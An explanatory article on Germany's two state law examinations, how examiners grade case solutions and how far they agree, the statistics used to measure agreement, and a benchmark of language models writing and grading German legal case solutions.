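# Language models and German law examinations: how well they answer, how well they grade, and what follows for legal training

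## The German law examinations and what they test

In Germany a person becomes a fully qualified lawyer by passing two state examinations, the first at the end of a university law course and the second after two years of practical training. Both consist mainly of long written papers. In the first, candidates receive invented facts and write a case solution (*Falllösung*), a continuous legal argument in which they examine and decide every claim or offence the facts raise. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write case solutions that earn a pass, and researchers are testing whether they can also grade students' solutions.

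### The route to qualification

A federal statute, the Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Judiciary Act* (1972), sets the general rules for legal training. The sixteen federal states set the details, so the number of papers and the permitted aids vary across the country, but future judges, prosecutors, attorneys and notaries all take the same two examinations. *Artificial Intelligence in German Legal Education* (Hacker, 2026) uses the German term for a jurist trained this way, *Einheitsjurist*, or unified jurist.

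University study lasts four and a half years under the Act, though many students take longer. It covers civil law, criminal law, public law and procedure, plus a specialisation of the student's choice. In the first examination, the university examines the specialisation for 30 per cent of the overall mark, and the state examines the compulsory subjects for the other 70 per cent. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *Initial training of judges and prosecutors in the European Union*, which uses text supplied by the German authorities, candidates in the state part write five to seven five-hour papers; Hacker puts the upper end at eight. Universität Bremen's *State Examination* describes a common pattern of three papers in civil law, two in public law and one in criminal law, and OLG Düsseldorf's *Berechnung der Gesamtnote der staatlichen Pflichtfachprüfung* gives the same split for North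 Rhine-Westphalia. An oral examination follows, which in North Rhine-Westphalia consists of a short talk and a discussion with the examiners. The Act caps the oral share at 40 per cent, so the written papers always count for most of the mark in the state part.

Those who pass the first examination may enter the *Referendariat*, the practical training. Trainees work at a civil court, at a prosecutor's office or criminal court, at an administrative authority and, for nine months, with a lawyer. Between the 18th and the 21st month, they sit the eight to eleven papers of the second examination, again five hours each. Unlike in the first examination, candidates typically draft a judgment or an indictment from a case file. In 2023, 9,217 people passed the first examination and 8,358 the second, according to Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg's *Ergebnisse der juristischen Prüfungen 2023 (bundesweit)*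 (2025).

In the first examination, candidates work essentially with the bare text of the statutes. States also regulate what candidates may write in their statute books. Beck's *Prüfungsordnungen der Bundesländer*, a publisher's overview from 2022–23, lists one state that allows unlimited handwritten cross-references between sections, another that allows up to twenty in pencil per double page, and a third that allows none. For the second examination, most states also permit certain commentaries, which explain a statute section by section and collect the case law on it. Candidates used to bring these in print. In October 2026, about 200 trainees in Rhineland-Palatinate became the first to read them on a second screen, beside the laptop on which they wrote their eight papers, according to beck-aktuell's *Zweites Examen in Rheinland-Pfalz* (2026). The state had introduced typed papers in 2021,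 and its examiners have marked on screen for years. Typed papers also make automated grading easier, because a program can read them without anyone transcribing handwriting first.

Each state's examination office runs the state part. Its examiners come from universities and legal practice. Saxony's training act, the *Sächsisches Juristenausbildungsgesetz* (Freistaat Sachsen, 2014), admits law professors, judges, prosecutors, notaries and attorneys. Two examiners usually mark each script, and they often disagree. Under the same act, candidates in the state part should show that they understand the law and can apply it, and that they have the knowledge this requires, including the law's historical, social and philosophical foundations. The act gives the first examination the character of a competition, because its result also serves as the entry test for practical training.

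### The appraisal style

A case solution follows a prescribed form, the appraisal style (*Gutachtenstil*), which moves from an open question to an answer in four steps. The *Obersatz* poses the question, usually in the conditional. The *Definition* explains what the legal requirement means. The *Subsumtion* (subsumption) shows whether the facts meet that requirement. The *Ergebnis* states the result.

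Take a simple case. Ben leans his unlocked bicycle against the wall of a bakery and goes in to buy bread. Anna, who has been looking for a bicycle, rides it home and means to keep it. Is she guilty of theft under section 242 of the Criminal Code? The section requires that a person take away a movable thing belonging to someone else, with the intention of unlawfully appropriating it. A student opens with the overall question (Anna could be guilty of theft by riding off on Ben's bicycle) and then works through the requirements one at a time. That the bicycle is a movable thing and belongs to Ben needs one sentence. The taking needs all four steps:

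- *Obersatz*: Anna would have to have taken the bicycle away.
- *Definition*: A person takes a thing away by ending another's custody of it without that person's consent and establishing new custody. Custody means actual control over a thing together with the will to control it, as people would see it in everyday life.
- *Subsumtion*: Ben was inside the shop and had not locked the bicycle. But he knew where it stood, could return to it within moments and plainly meant to ride it home, and a passer-by would still have regarded it as under the control of a customer. He therefore kept custody. Anna rode away without his consent, and once she was out of his reach she alone controlled the bicycle.
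- *Ergebnis*: Anna took the bicycle away.

The student then analyses Anna's intention in the same way and closes by answering the opening question. A real exam answer contains dozens of such units nested inside one another, and part of the skill is deciding which need full treatment and which need only a sentence.

Small changes in the facts change the analysis. Suppose Anna wanted only to ride to the station and bring the bicycle back an hour later. She has still taken it away, but she has not committed theft because she does not intend to deprive Ben of it permanently. She may instead have committed the lesser offence of using a vehicle without permission. If she planned to leave it unlocked at the station, where Ben would recover it only by luck, the student has to argue whether she intended to deprive him of it permanently. Memorising the definition of theft is not enough to answer these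 questions. Examiners award marks largely for the argument that applies the definition to the bakery, the missing lock and the station.

German judgments use the opposite order, the *Urteilsstil*, which states the result first and then the reasons. A court would write that Anna is guilty of theft because she took Ben's bicycle in order to keep it, and that Ben still had custody because he had only stepped into the shop for a moment. Trainees have to learn this style for the second examination, where they draft judgments. Students in the first examination may use it for points that nobody could dispute, such as whether a bicycle is a movable thing, but they lose marks if they use it on points that are open to dispute.

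### Grades, failure and careers

Examiners grade on a scale from 0 to 18 points, set by a federal ordinance of 1981, the *Verordnung über eine Noten- und Punkteskala* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1981). The ordinance names and briefly describes each grade, and it uses one set of bands for a single paper and another for the overall mark. The last two columns of the table show the 2025 results in Baden-Württemberg, a large state, from its examination office's annual report, the *Bericht des Landesjustizprüfungsamts des Landes Baden-Württemberg für das Jahr 2025*. They exclude candidates who had already passed and sat again for a better grade.

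| Grade | Single paper | Overall mark | Description in the ordinance | First examination, state part | Second examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sehr gut* (very good) | 16–18 | 14.00–18.00 | particularly outstanding | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| *gut* (good) | 13–15 | 11.50–13.99 | well above average requirements | 3.94% | 3.43% |
| *vollbefriedigend* (fully satisfactory) | 10–12 | 9.00–11.49 | above average requirements | 15.94% | 20.36% |
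| *befriedigend* (satisfactory) | 7–9 | 6.50–8.99 | average in every respect | 26.93% | 35.15% |
| *ausreichend* (sufficient) | 4–6 | 4.00–6.49 | has defects but still meets average requirements | 29.45% | 30.18% |
| *mangelhaft* (deficient) | 1–3 | 1.50–3.99 | considerable defects, no longer usable as a whole | 23.66% failed, both grades together | 10.77% failed, both grades together |
| *ungenügend* (insufficient) | 0 | 0–1.49 | completely unusable | | |

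The pass mark is 4 out of 18 points. The ordinance ties grade points to verbal descriptions and does not specify how much of a solution each grade requires, so a 4 does not mean that 4/18 of the answer is right. Graders who count points therefore need their own conversion table. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German law cases for language models, uses one in which a solution needs 50 of 100 raw points to reach a 4.

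A 9 on a single paper is at the top of "satisfactory", but an overall mark of 9.00 is at the bottom of "fully satisfactory". Under the ordinance, examiners must calculate the overall mark to two decimal places and may not round it, so 8.99 stays in the lower band. They may depart from the calculated mark by up to a third of a grade's range if that better reflects the candidate's overall performance, but they may not turn a fail into a pass this way.

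Only one of the 1,192 candidates in the first column reached "very good". The top grades are slightly more common in Bavaria, where 0.53 per cent of candidates received "very good" and 4.76 per cent "good" in 2023, according to the Bayerische Justiz. Hacker puts the average examination score at around 6 points. A language model that scores 10 out of 18 on a paper has therefore done better than most candidates, although that score looks modest to a reader used to other scales.

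Hacker puts the national failure rate for the first examination at 25 to 30 per cent. In Bavaria, 735 of 2,611 candidates (28.15 per cent) failed the state part in 2024, according to the Bayerische Justiz. The Bavarian figure is probably somewhat high because it includes people who sat again to improve a pass. In Baden-Württemberg, many such candidates broke off when the papers went badly, and the statistics count them as having failed. The university part is much easier to pass. At Mainz, only 10 of 149 candidates failed it in autumn 2025, and the average was 8.33 points, according to Universität Mainz's *Statistik der Schwerpunktbereichsprüfungen Herbst 2025* (2026). The university part also raises overall marks. In Baden-Württemberg in 2025, about 26 per cent of those who passed the state part had 9 points or more in it, while 38 per cent of those who received a certificate for the whole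 first examination had 9 points or more overall. Employers comparing candidates across universities therefore have some reason to look at the state mark separately.

A candidate who fails the state part may repeat it once. A failed attempt does not count if the candidate registered early enough in the course, and many candidates use this early attempt (*Freiversuch*). In Baden-Württemberg, 14 per cent of those who used it in 2025 failed, compared with 40 per cent of those who first sat the examination later, though students who feel well prepared are also more likely to sit it early. Of the 120 who repeated the examination after failing, 59 failed again and could no longer enter the legal professions. A proposal to allow a third attempt has not won a majority, which Daniela Brückner, state secretary in the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, regretted in beck-aktuell's *Eins, zwei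 oder drei?* (2026). Some universities now include a bachelor's degree in the law course, which students can keep even if they fail the state part, according to one such announcement carried by the science news service idw.

The grade also matters for those who pass. Thye, Castendiek and Haidar Aly (2026), in *Auf dem zweiten Auge blind*, point out that the constitution requires the state to appoint the best candidates and that the examination grade is the main measure used to identify them, so it often decides who becomes a judge or prosecutor. The usual threshold is 9 points, known as a *Prädikatsexamen*. About 30 per cent of candidates reach it in the first examination and about 20 per cent in the second, according to Hacker. Attorneys need only pass both examinations. Because grades matter so much, many students pay 2,000 to 4,000 euros or more for a private revision course. In September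 2026 the national lawyers' congress voted for thorough reform of the system, according to beck-aktuell's *Abstimmung auf Deutschem Juristentag* (2026).

### Marking a case solution by machine

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The text a user gives it is called the prompt. For a law case, the prompt might contain the facts, the question and an instruction to answer in the appraisal style. The model then writes a case solution of several pages.

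For grading, the person who sets a case usually also writes a sample solution, which shows one good way to solve it. A rubric divides the expected answer into criteria and assigns points to each. For Anna's case, it might award two points for the definition of taking away, four for the argument about Ben's custody while he was in the bakery, and four for her intention. A model grader is a language model that produces a score, with or without written reasons. Its prompt contains the case, the sample solution, the answer to be marked, and often a rubric. Research papers call this method LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model).

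A simple program could grade a multiple-choice question such as "Is Anna guilty of theft, yes or no?" by comparing the answer with a key, without any grasp of law. A case solution has no such key, so examiners grade the whole written argument. Suppose two students both conclude that Anna committed theft. One explains why Ben kept custody of a bicycle he could not see. The other writes, in faultless legal German, that custody means actual control with the will to control, that Anna ended Ben's custody, and that she therefore took the bicycle away. The second student never applies the definition to the facts. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent prose can hide a missing subsumption in this way. A program that checked only the result, or counted the words an answer shares with the sample solution, would grade the two students much alike.

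A grader can also make the opposite mistake. A third student might argue well, contrary to the sample solution, that leaving the bicycle at the station is not theft. A grader who follows the sample solution line by line would mark this down, even though the student has done what the examination requires. The later parts of the answer will also differ from the sample because they build on a different conclusion, and the grader has to judge whether they are consistent with that conclusion.

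Nagl and colleagues note that each of the form's four steps corresponds to a part of the text that a grader can find, so graders can use a rubric to check whether the definition is there and whether the facts are applied to it. An ordinary essay would leave them with only a general impression of quality. It is harder to specify in a rubric how many points a thin but correct argument deserves, and experienced examiners also disagree about this.

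## How human examiners grade and how agreement is measured

Researchers test a model grader by comparing its grades with those of human examiners. This comparison means little without a measure of how closely the examiners agree with each other. German legal scholars have published very little on this, and the most informative experiment is small.

### Fifteen scripts and 230 grades

For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024), Hufeld had 23 people each grade ten scripts from a set of 15, so that every script received 15 or 16 grades. Third-semester students at LMU Munich had written the scripts as a two-hour practice paper in administrative law, about a court action against the withdrawal of a pub licence. Hufeld chose scripts from across the grading scale and removed the names. The graders were typical of those who mark beginners' papers at German universities, mostly doctoral students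 and lawyers with good examination results. They received the facts of the case and the sample solution, and graded in the usual way, without a rubric.

The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. The graders agreed most on a weak script, which received between 2 and 5 points, and least on a good one, which received 4 points from one grader and 14 from another.

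A single outlier can widen such a range, and a real candidate usually has two examiners, not sixteen, so it helps to compare the grades in Hufeld's table in pairs. In a third of all possible pairs, the two grades were at least three points apart. In Bavaria's state examination, a third examiner is brought in when the gap is that large, and the two grades are averaged when it is smaller.

Hufeld infers from the Bavarian rule that examination offices tolerate a deviation of about one point from a script's true grade. Nobody can observe the true grade, so Hufeld takes the mean of all the script's grades as the best estimate. Hufeld calculates that only 42 per cent of grades were acceptable by this standard, assuming a bell curve with the average standard deviation of 1.85 points (roughly, the typical distance of a grade from its script's mean). A direct count from the table gives 109 of 230,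 or 47 per cent. For 90 per cent of grades to be within one point of the mean, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.6.

Examiners also disagreed about whether some scripts should pass. Four scripts had a mean grade below the pass mark of 4, yet 27 of their 61 grades were passes. Two others had a mean just above 4, and 11 of their 31 grades were fails.

Hufeld warns against applying these figures to the state examinations, where the papers are longer and the examiners more experienced. Experienced examiners may well agree more closely, but no published experiment has tested this. Large gaps seem to occur in the state examinations too. Schleswig-Holstein's examination rules provide for cases in which two examiners differ by more than six points, and Hufeld cites a published case in which the deciding examiner graded a paper six points lower than the first examiner had.

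### One examiner and the average of many

In a similar but much earlier American experiment, *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968), 16 law schools put the same one-hour question into their final examinations in contract law. Each school sent in five answers, and the professors graded all 80 on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation for a single professor was .58, which means, roughly, that 58% of the variation in grades came from differences between the answers and the rest from the graders. The reliability of the mean of all the professors' grades was .96. Klein and Hart described this as high agreement.

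The two figures are consistent with each other. If graders' errors are independent, they partly cancel out in an average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* graders, where *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability of the mean = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

With *r* = .58, the average of two graders' marks has a reliability of .73. For seventeen graders, the figure is .96. Seventeen is the number of professors given in *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers. Averaging also helps candidates in the state examinations, because their overall mark combines several papers. If Hufeld's standard deviation of 1.85 points applied there, and a different examiner graded each of six papers, the error in the average would be about 0.76 points. The overall mark is thus considerably more dependable than the grade on any one paper, though an error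 of that size can still decide whether a candidate reaches 9.00.

Averaging grades cannot remove errors that all graders share. In Klein and Hart's data, the mean grade correlated .56 with the length of the answer and .25 with the quality of the handwriting. Length may partly reflect substance, since a student who sees more issues writes more. *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970) found that high grades went with writing on the major issues and arguing both sides. Handwriting is harder to defend as a sign of legal skill. Two laymen also graded the scripts, and their average correlated .63 with the professors'. Much of what separates good answers from bad ones is therefore visible to a reader without legal training, and a language model could reach a respectable correlation by picking up the same outward signs.

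### Differences between groups and states

The largest German study of group differences covers about 20,000 candidates who sat the state examinations in North Rhine-Westphalia between 2006 and 2016. The state's justice ministry commissioned it after the same researchers had found such differences in a smaller study, according to Hertie School's *Frauen werden im juristischen Staatsexamen schlechter beurteilt als Männer* (2018). In the oral part of the second examination, women and people with a migration background did worse than men without a migration background who had the same school-leaving and written grades. Emanuel Towfigh, one of the researchers, stressed in an interview with djbz, *Ergebnisunterschiede sind Ausdruck eines fundamentalen gesellschaftlichen Problems*, that the study found correlations and did not prove a cause.

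The examiners' perception of candidates may explain part of these differences. They are much smaller in the written papers, where, as Heppner and Wienfort point out, a code number hides the candidate's name, sex and skin colour. According to the German women lawyers' association (djb, 2018), the gap between men and women in the oral examination disappears when women are among the examiners. The Hertie School noted that the researchers could not run the same test for origin because too few examiners had a migration background.

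The gap matters most at the 9-point threshold for a distinction. Rheinische Post's *Benachteiligung im Staatsexamen* (2018) reports that 12 per cent fewer women make the step up to that grade. *Geschlechts- und Herkunftseffekte bei der Benotung juristischer Staatsprüfungen*, by Towfigh, Traxler and Glöckner, cites a 2015 study that found a pay gap of 14 per cent, soon after graduation, in favour of lawyers with a distinction.

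Grades also differ by state (*Land*). Nagl cites a 2017 comparison by Kähler, Engel and Ritter of second-examination results in ten states. Such differences can come from the examiners, the exam papers or the candidates who choose to train in each state, so they are weaker evidence of uneven grading than differences among sixteen grades for the same script.

### Three kinds of noise, and what reduces them

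Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same, and they distinguish three kinds. Dötterl (2026), in *KI-Korrektur in der Klausur*, applies these three kinds to the grading of law exam papers.

*Level noise* is a difference in severity between examiners. One examiner might give a typical script 7 points, while another would consider 5 generous. In a stark case from Hufeld's table, two people graded the same ten scripts, and their averages were 8.4 and 4.7 points. The first passed all ten, and the second failed five.

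*Stable pattern noise* remains even among equally strict examiners, because they value different things. In Dötterl's examples, one examiner rewards a clean structure and precise citations, another wants completeness, and a third gives 10 points or more to a script that handles the main issues cleverly and leaves out minor ones. This noise also appears in Hufeld's data, where the same grader gave one script the lowest grade it received and another script the highest it received.

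*Occasion noise* is the variation in the grades one examiner would give the same script on different occasions. A mediocre script can look better after three weak ones than after three strong ones, and a grade given late in the evening may differ from one given in the morning. Hufeld's experiment could not measure this because nobody graded the same script twice.

Examination offices can reduce all three without AI. Examiners can first grade a few common scripts and discuss the results, which brings their levels closer together. Organisers can also include scripts with known scores in the pile to catch an examiner who is becoming stricter or more lenient. Nagl describes both methods as standard practice in high-stakes testing elsewhere. A shared rubric mainly addresses pattern noise. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025) found that graders who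 use one end up closer together, but according to Nagl they still differ in severity and read the same criteria differently.

A second examiner helps against every kind of noise, provided the second grade is independent. Nagl reports that graders drift towards a grade they have already seen. If the second examiner knows that the first gave a 5, the two grades will be closer than they would otherwise have been, but no more accurate. Thye and colleagues therefore propose that the second examiner not see the first grade. States could introduce this quickly, and it would also produce data that Germany lacks on how far examiners agree in the real examination.

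### Measures of agreement

Studies of model graders use several statistics to measure agreement, and a grader can do well on one and badly on another. In the formulas below, *x* is the human grade for a script and *y* is the model's.

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two sets of grades rise and fall together, from −1 to 1:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

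Here *x̄* and *ȳ* are the mean grades. The formula uses only distances from each grader's own mean, so a difference in severity does not affect the result.

*Mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap between the two grades, in grade points and regardless of direction.

*Cohen's kappa* counts how often two graders choose exactly the same category and corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

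*p*ₒ is the share of scripts on which the two examiners agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of each grade as they actually did, but at random. If two examiners each pass 80 per cent of scripts, they would agree on 68 per cent by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84 per cent, kappa is only 0.5. Plain kappa is harsh on the 19-step scale from 0 to 18, because it counts a 7 against an 8 as the same disagreement as a 7 against a 15.

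*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) corrects this by weighting each disagreement by the square of its size:

QWK = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / 18²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of scripts to which the human gave grade *i* and the model grade *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Because gaps are squared, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The constant 18² cancels out, so QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected by chance.

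The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) splits the variance of the grades into parts:

ICC = *σ*²(scripts) / [*σ*²(scripts) + *σ*²(graders) + *σ*²(rest)]

Researchers write this version as ICC(2,1). It measures the reliability of a single grader drawn from a larger pool and counts differences in severity as disagreement. It works for any number of graders, so researchers prefer it when several examiners grade each script. For example, Nagl reports a value of .63 for the three blind reviewers who graded solutions for the BenGER benchmark.

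An ICC also depends on how much the scripts differ in quality. Hufeld reports .62 for one set of five scripts and .86 for another, and takes the difference as a sign that some scripts are more disputed than others. The standard deviations and mean grades suggest a simpler reason. The graders disagreed about equally in both sets, with average standard deviations of 1.76 and 1.80 grade points, but the mean grades ran from 3.75 to 8.88 in the first set and from 3.00 to 14.07 in the second. When scripts are further apart, the same disagreement makes up a smaller share of the total variance, so the ICC rises, as does QWK. A study that tests a model grader on a few excellent and a few very poor scripts will therefore report better agreement than one that uses scripts from the middle of the scale, where most real candidates are.

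### A worked example

Suppose a human examiner gives five scripts 2, 4, 7, 9 and 12 points, and a model gives each script three points more. Because the difference is constant, the Pearson correlation is 1, while the mean absolute error is 3. To calculate QWK, we first square the gap for each script, which gives 9 every time. Pairing each human grade with each model grade gives 25 combinations, and their average squared gap of 34.12 is the value expected by chance. QWK is therefore 1 − 9/34.12, or about 0.74.

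An uneven model grader might match the human on the first four scripts but give the best one a 7 instead of a 12.

| | Generous grader | Uneven grader |
|---|---|---|
| Grades (human: 2, 4, 7, 9, 12) | 5, 7, 10, 12, 15 | 2, 4, 7, 9, 7 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Mean absolute error | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Cohen's kappa, exact grade | −0.09 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa, pass or fail | 0.00 | 1.00 |
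| QWK | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The two graders have nearly the same QWK and ICC, but they make very different mistakes. The generous grader gets every grade wrong and passes the one script that should fail. The uneven grader makes only one mistake, giving the best candidate five points too few, which lowers that script from "fully satisfactory" to "satisfactory". The generous grader has the higher correlation, and the uneven grader has the lower mean error. All four measures describe a whole set of scripts, so none of them shows whether the grade on a particular script is right. Finding the failing script that passed requires checking the grades one by one.

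The generous grader is consistently three points too high, so anyone with a few human grades for comparison can correct it by subtracting three points. No such adjustment works for the uneven grader, because its other four grades give no sign that the fifth is wrong. A high correlation with a large mean error is therefore more promising than it looks, provided the gap is the same on new scripts.

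The example so far has treated the human grades as correct, but they contain errors too, which limit how closely any model can match them. If the errors are random, a grader's correlation with the true grades is the square root of that grader's reliability. A flawless model would therefore correlate at only about .76 with one of Klein and Hart's professors (√.58), but at about .98 with the mean of them all (√.96). A correlation of .76 with a single examiner may be the highest a model can reach, whereas the same correlation with the mean of a large panel leaves much room for improvement. Nagl found that studies of model graders use different reference grades and rarely report how far their human graders agreed with each other.

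## How well language models solve German law cases

In May 2026, the best language models passed about four in five German practice cases from a student law journal, with an average grade of about 7 out of 18. Most of the other models failed more of these cases than they passed. Nagl and colleagues obtained these figures with the BenGER benchmark, which also includes newly written cases and solutions by people working without AI. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and there is less evidence on how well the newer ones solve German cases.

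### An early test in Passau

In 2024, researchers at the University of Passau tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on tasks from German legal education. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) report in *GPBam*, a newer benchmark from Passau, that the models did worse as the material became more doctrinal. When labelling the parts of the appraisal style or working with whole legal opinions instead of short passages, the models did no better than a program that registers which words a text contains but ignores their order. Giving the models more text at once did not help, and neither did better prompts.

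A model labelling a sentence has to recognise whether the sentence defines a legal requirement or applies it to the facts. Examiners give the most credit for the application, so the failure at this task suggested that models might grade poorly. It was weaker evidence that they would write poorly, because a model might produce a passable case solution without being able to label its parts, just as people can follow a pattern they cannot name.

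### Twelve systems and three sets of tasks

Nagl and colleagues took 581 of BenGER's cases from the *Zeitschrift für das Juristische Studium*, a journal for law students that publishes practice cases with sample solutions. These cases cover civil, criminal and public law, and range from exercises for beginners to papers at the level of the first state examination, with a few from the second. Legal specialists on the team wrote 15 new cases, which are harder than beginners' exercises but simpler than a full paper in the first state examination. The team also wrote 531 short questions on basic legal principles, to be answered yes or no with brief reasons.

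Nagl and colleagues gave each of 12 systems the facts of a case and detailed instructions in German. They told each system to write a complete solution in the appraisal style, to concentrate on the difficult points and deal briefly with the obvious ones, and not to invent facts. Where several legal views were defensible, the system was to present the main ones, choose one and apply it consistently.

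Each system wrote one answer per case without search tools or statute texts, so it had to recall every provision from its training. Candidates in the state examinations can consult the statutes. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 against the sample solution, using a rubric with ten criteria. Its scores for a small sample of answers roughly matched those of human reviewers. An answer needed at least 50 raw points to pass.

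Gemini 3.1 Pro took 73 seconds on average to answer a journal case and wrote about 1,560 words at a cost of 4 US cents. Claude Opus 4.7 took 75 seconds and wrote about 1,710 words for 18 cents.

Some answers hit a length limit and broke off. Nagl and colleagues regenerated 1,072 of the journal answers with a higher limit, but some incomplete answers to the new cases remained in the results. These included six of the 15 by Qwen3.5-122B and four of the 15 by Qwen3.6-35B, so these two models would probably have scored better with a higher limit.

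### Scores and pass rates

The table shows the average results. "Flagship" means the closed models that Nagl and colleagues placed in the top tier, and "small closed" means cheaper and faster models from the same companies.

| System | Type | Journal cases: raw points | Passed | Grade points | New cases: raw points | Passed | Grade points | Yes/no questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
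| Gemini 3.1 Pro | flagship | 61.8 | 83% | 7.33 | 68.3 | 93% | 9.60 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | flagship | 60.4 | 78% | 6.99 | 66.6 | 100% | 8.47 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | flagship | 58.7 | 76% | 6.54 | 69.3 | 93% | 9.47 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | flagship | 51.5 | 50% | 4.87 | 58.9 | 73% | 6.47 | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 50.1 | 45% | 4.53 | 56.1 | 67% | 5.73 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | small closed | 49.7 | 46% | 4.43 | 58.6 | 73% | 6.27 | 71% |
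| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open-weight | 45.9 | 30% | 3.68 | 49.3 | 47% | 4.00 | 69% |
| Gemini Flash (two models) | small closed | 44.6 | 26% | 3.48 | 63.5 | 87% | 7.73 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open-weight | 44.2 | 25% | 3.43 | 49.4 | 40% | 4.33 | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | open-weight | 39.8 | 13% | 2.84 | 42.4 | 27% | 3.60 | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open-weight | 36.1 | 4% | 2.36 | 37.8 | 20% | 2.60 | 77% |
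| Qwen3-235B | open-weight | 35.9 | 6% | 2.41 | 41.9 | 20% | 3.00 | 73% |
| People without AI | | | | | 50.0 | 52% | 4.72 | |

The flagship models passed 72 per cent of the journal cases on average, the small closed models 36 per cent and the open-weight models about 21 per cent. The new cases were easier for every system, with averages of 90, 80 and 37 per cent respectively. The Gemini Flash row exaggerates the difference between the two sets because Nagl and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for the new cases and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for everything else.

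Pass rates make the systems look further apart than raw points do. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 12 raw points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the journal cases, but it passed 83 per cent of them, compared with 45 per cent for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's average is almost exactly at the pass mark, so a small improvement would turn many of its fails into passes. Converting raw points to grade points has a similar effect, because a grade point takes only three or four raw points above the pass mark, compared with 11 to 13 below it.

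The average of 7.33 grade points on the journal cases would be "satisfactory" as an overall mark in the state examination and is slightly above the average examination score of about 6 that Hacker gives. The comparison is rough, because the journal cases include beginners' exercises and a model rather than state examiners graded the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged the 9 points needed for a distinction on the simpler new cases, but no system did on the journal cases.

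The systems' scores differ far less on the yes/no questions. They answered 69 to 83 per cent correctly, while always answering "yes" would have been right 52 per cent of the time. Llama 4 Maverick got 77 per cent right, more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek passed about ten times as many journal cases. A test that checked only whether a model reached the right result would therefore have ranked these two in the wrong order for their ability to write case solutions.

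Some models generate a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. To measure the effect of this, Nagl and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3-235B with and without it. The reasoning version scored 41.3 raw points on the new cases, and the other scored 37.8. This 3.5-point difference is small compared with the gap of roughly 28 points between Qwen3-235B and the best closed models.

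### The people who worked without AI

At the Benchathon, an event held by Nagl and colleagues, 33 people solved the 15 new cases. For each case, a participant was randomly assigned to work with or without access to a language model. Participants had two hours per case and could always consult statutes, legal databases, legal literature and the internet. The 65 solutions they wrote without AI averaged 50.0 raw points, and 52 per cent passed. Human reviewers graded 15 of these solutions and gave them nearly the same average, 50.7. The three best systems scored 17 to 19 points more than the people working without AI, who scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B. Solutions that participants wrote with AI scored much higher than those they wrote without it.

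The 33 participants were 14 law students at various stages, seven graduates, seven trainees in practical training and five people with no legal training. Twenty-three of them contributed solutions written without AI. Students wrote more than half of these solutions, and people without legal training wrote a few.

Candidates in the state examination solve longer and harder cases than the Benchathon participants did, in five hours and with little more than the bare statutes. They have usually prepared for a long time, and their careers depend on the result. The Benchathon participants had less preparation and nothing comparable at stake, which probably lowered their scores, but access to databases and simpler cases probably raised them. It is unknown which effect was larger.

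Participants could also skip cases, and the less experienced ones did so more often when they had to work without AI. The unaided solutions therefore come disproportionately from people with more experience, which makes the average somewhat higher than if everyone had solved every case.

The best models outscored this group on these 15 cases, but they would not necessarily outscore the candidates in a real examination. To test that, examiners would have to grade model answers mixed in with candidates' scripts from the same examination, without knowing which were which.

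### What goes wrong in the answers

Nagl and colleagues searched the scores for five error patterns. The table shows how often each occurred among the 6,959 answers to the journal cases.

| Pattern | Answers | Flagship | Small closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long but shallow | 992 | 20.2% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Wrong legal norm | 541 | 3.3% | 7.1% | 11.0% |
| Little or no subsumption | 10 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
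| Right result, weak subsumption | 18 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Wrong result, sound subsumption | 16 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

One in five flagship answers is long but shallow, meaning that it has more than 2,000 words but earns no more than half the marks for subsumption and for depth on the main problems. In Anna's case, such an answer might discuss at length whether a bicycle is a movable thing but settle the question of Ben's custody in one sentence. An examiner would see that the writer knows the law of theft but has missed the central issue.

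Few answers from the small closed models can have been long enough to count, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote about 700 words per journal case and GPT-5.4 mini about 1,570. Their low rate is therefore not evidence that they go deeper. Among the flagship models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the longest answers, averaging about 2,800 and 2,650 words. Length alone did not earn marks, since Sonnet scored nine points lower than GPT-5.4 despite writing slightly more.

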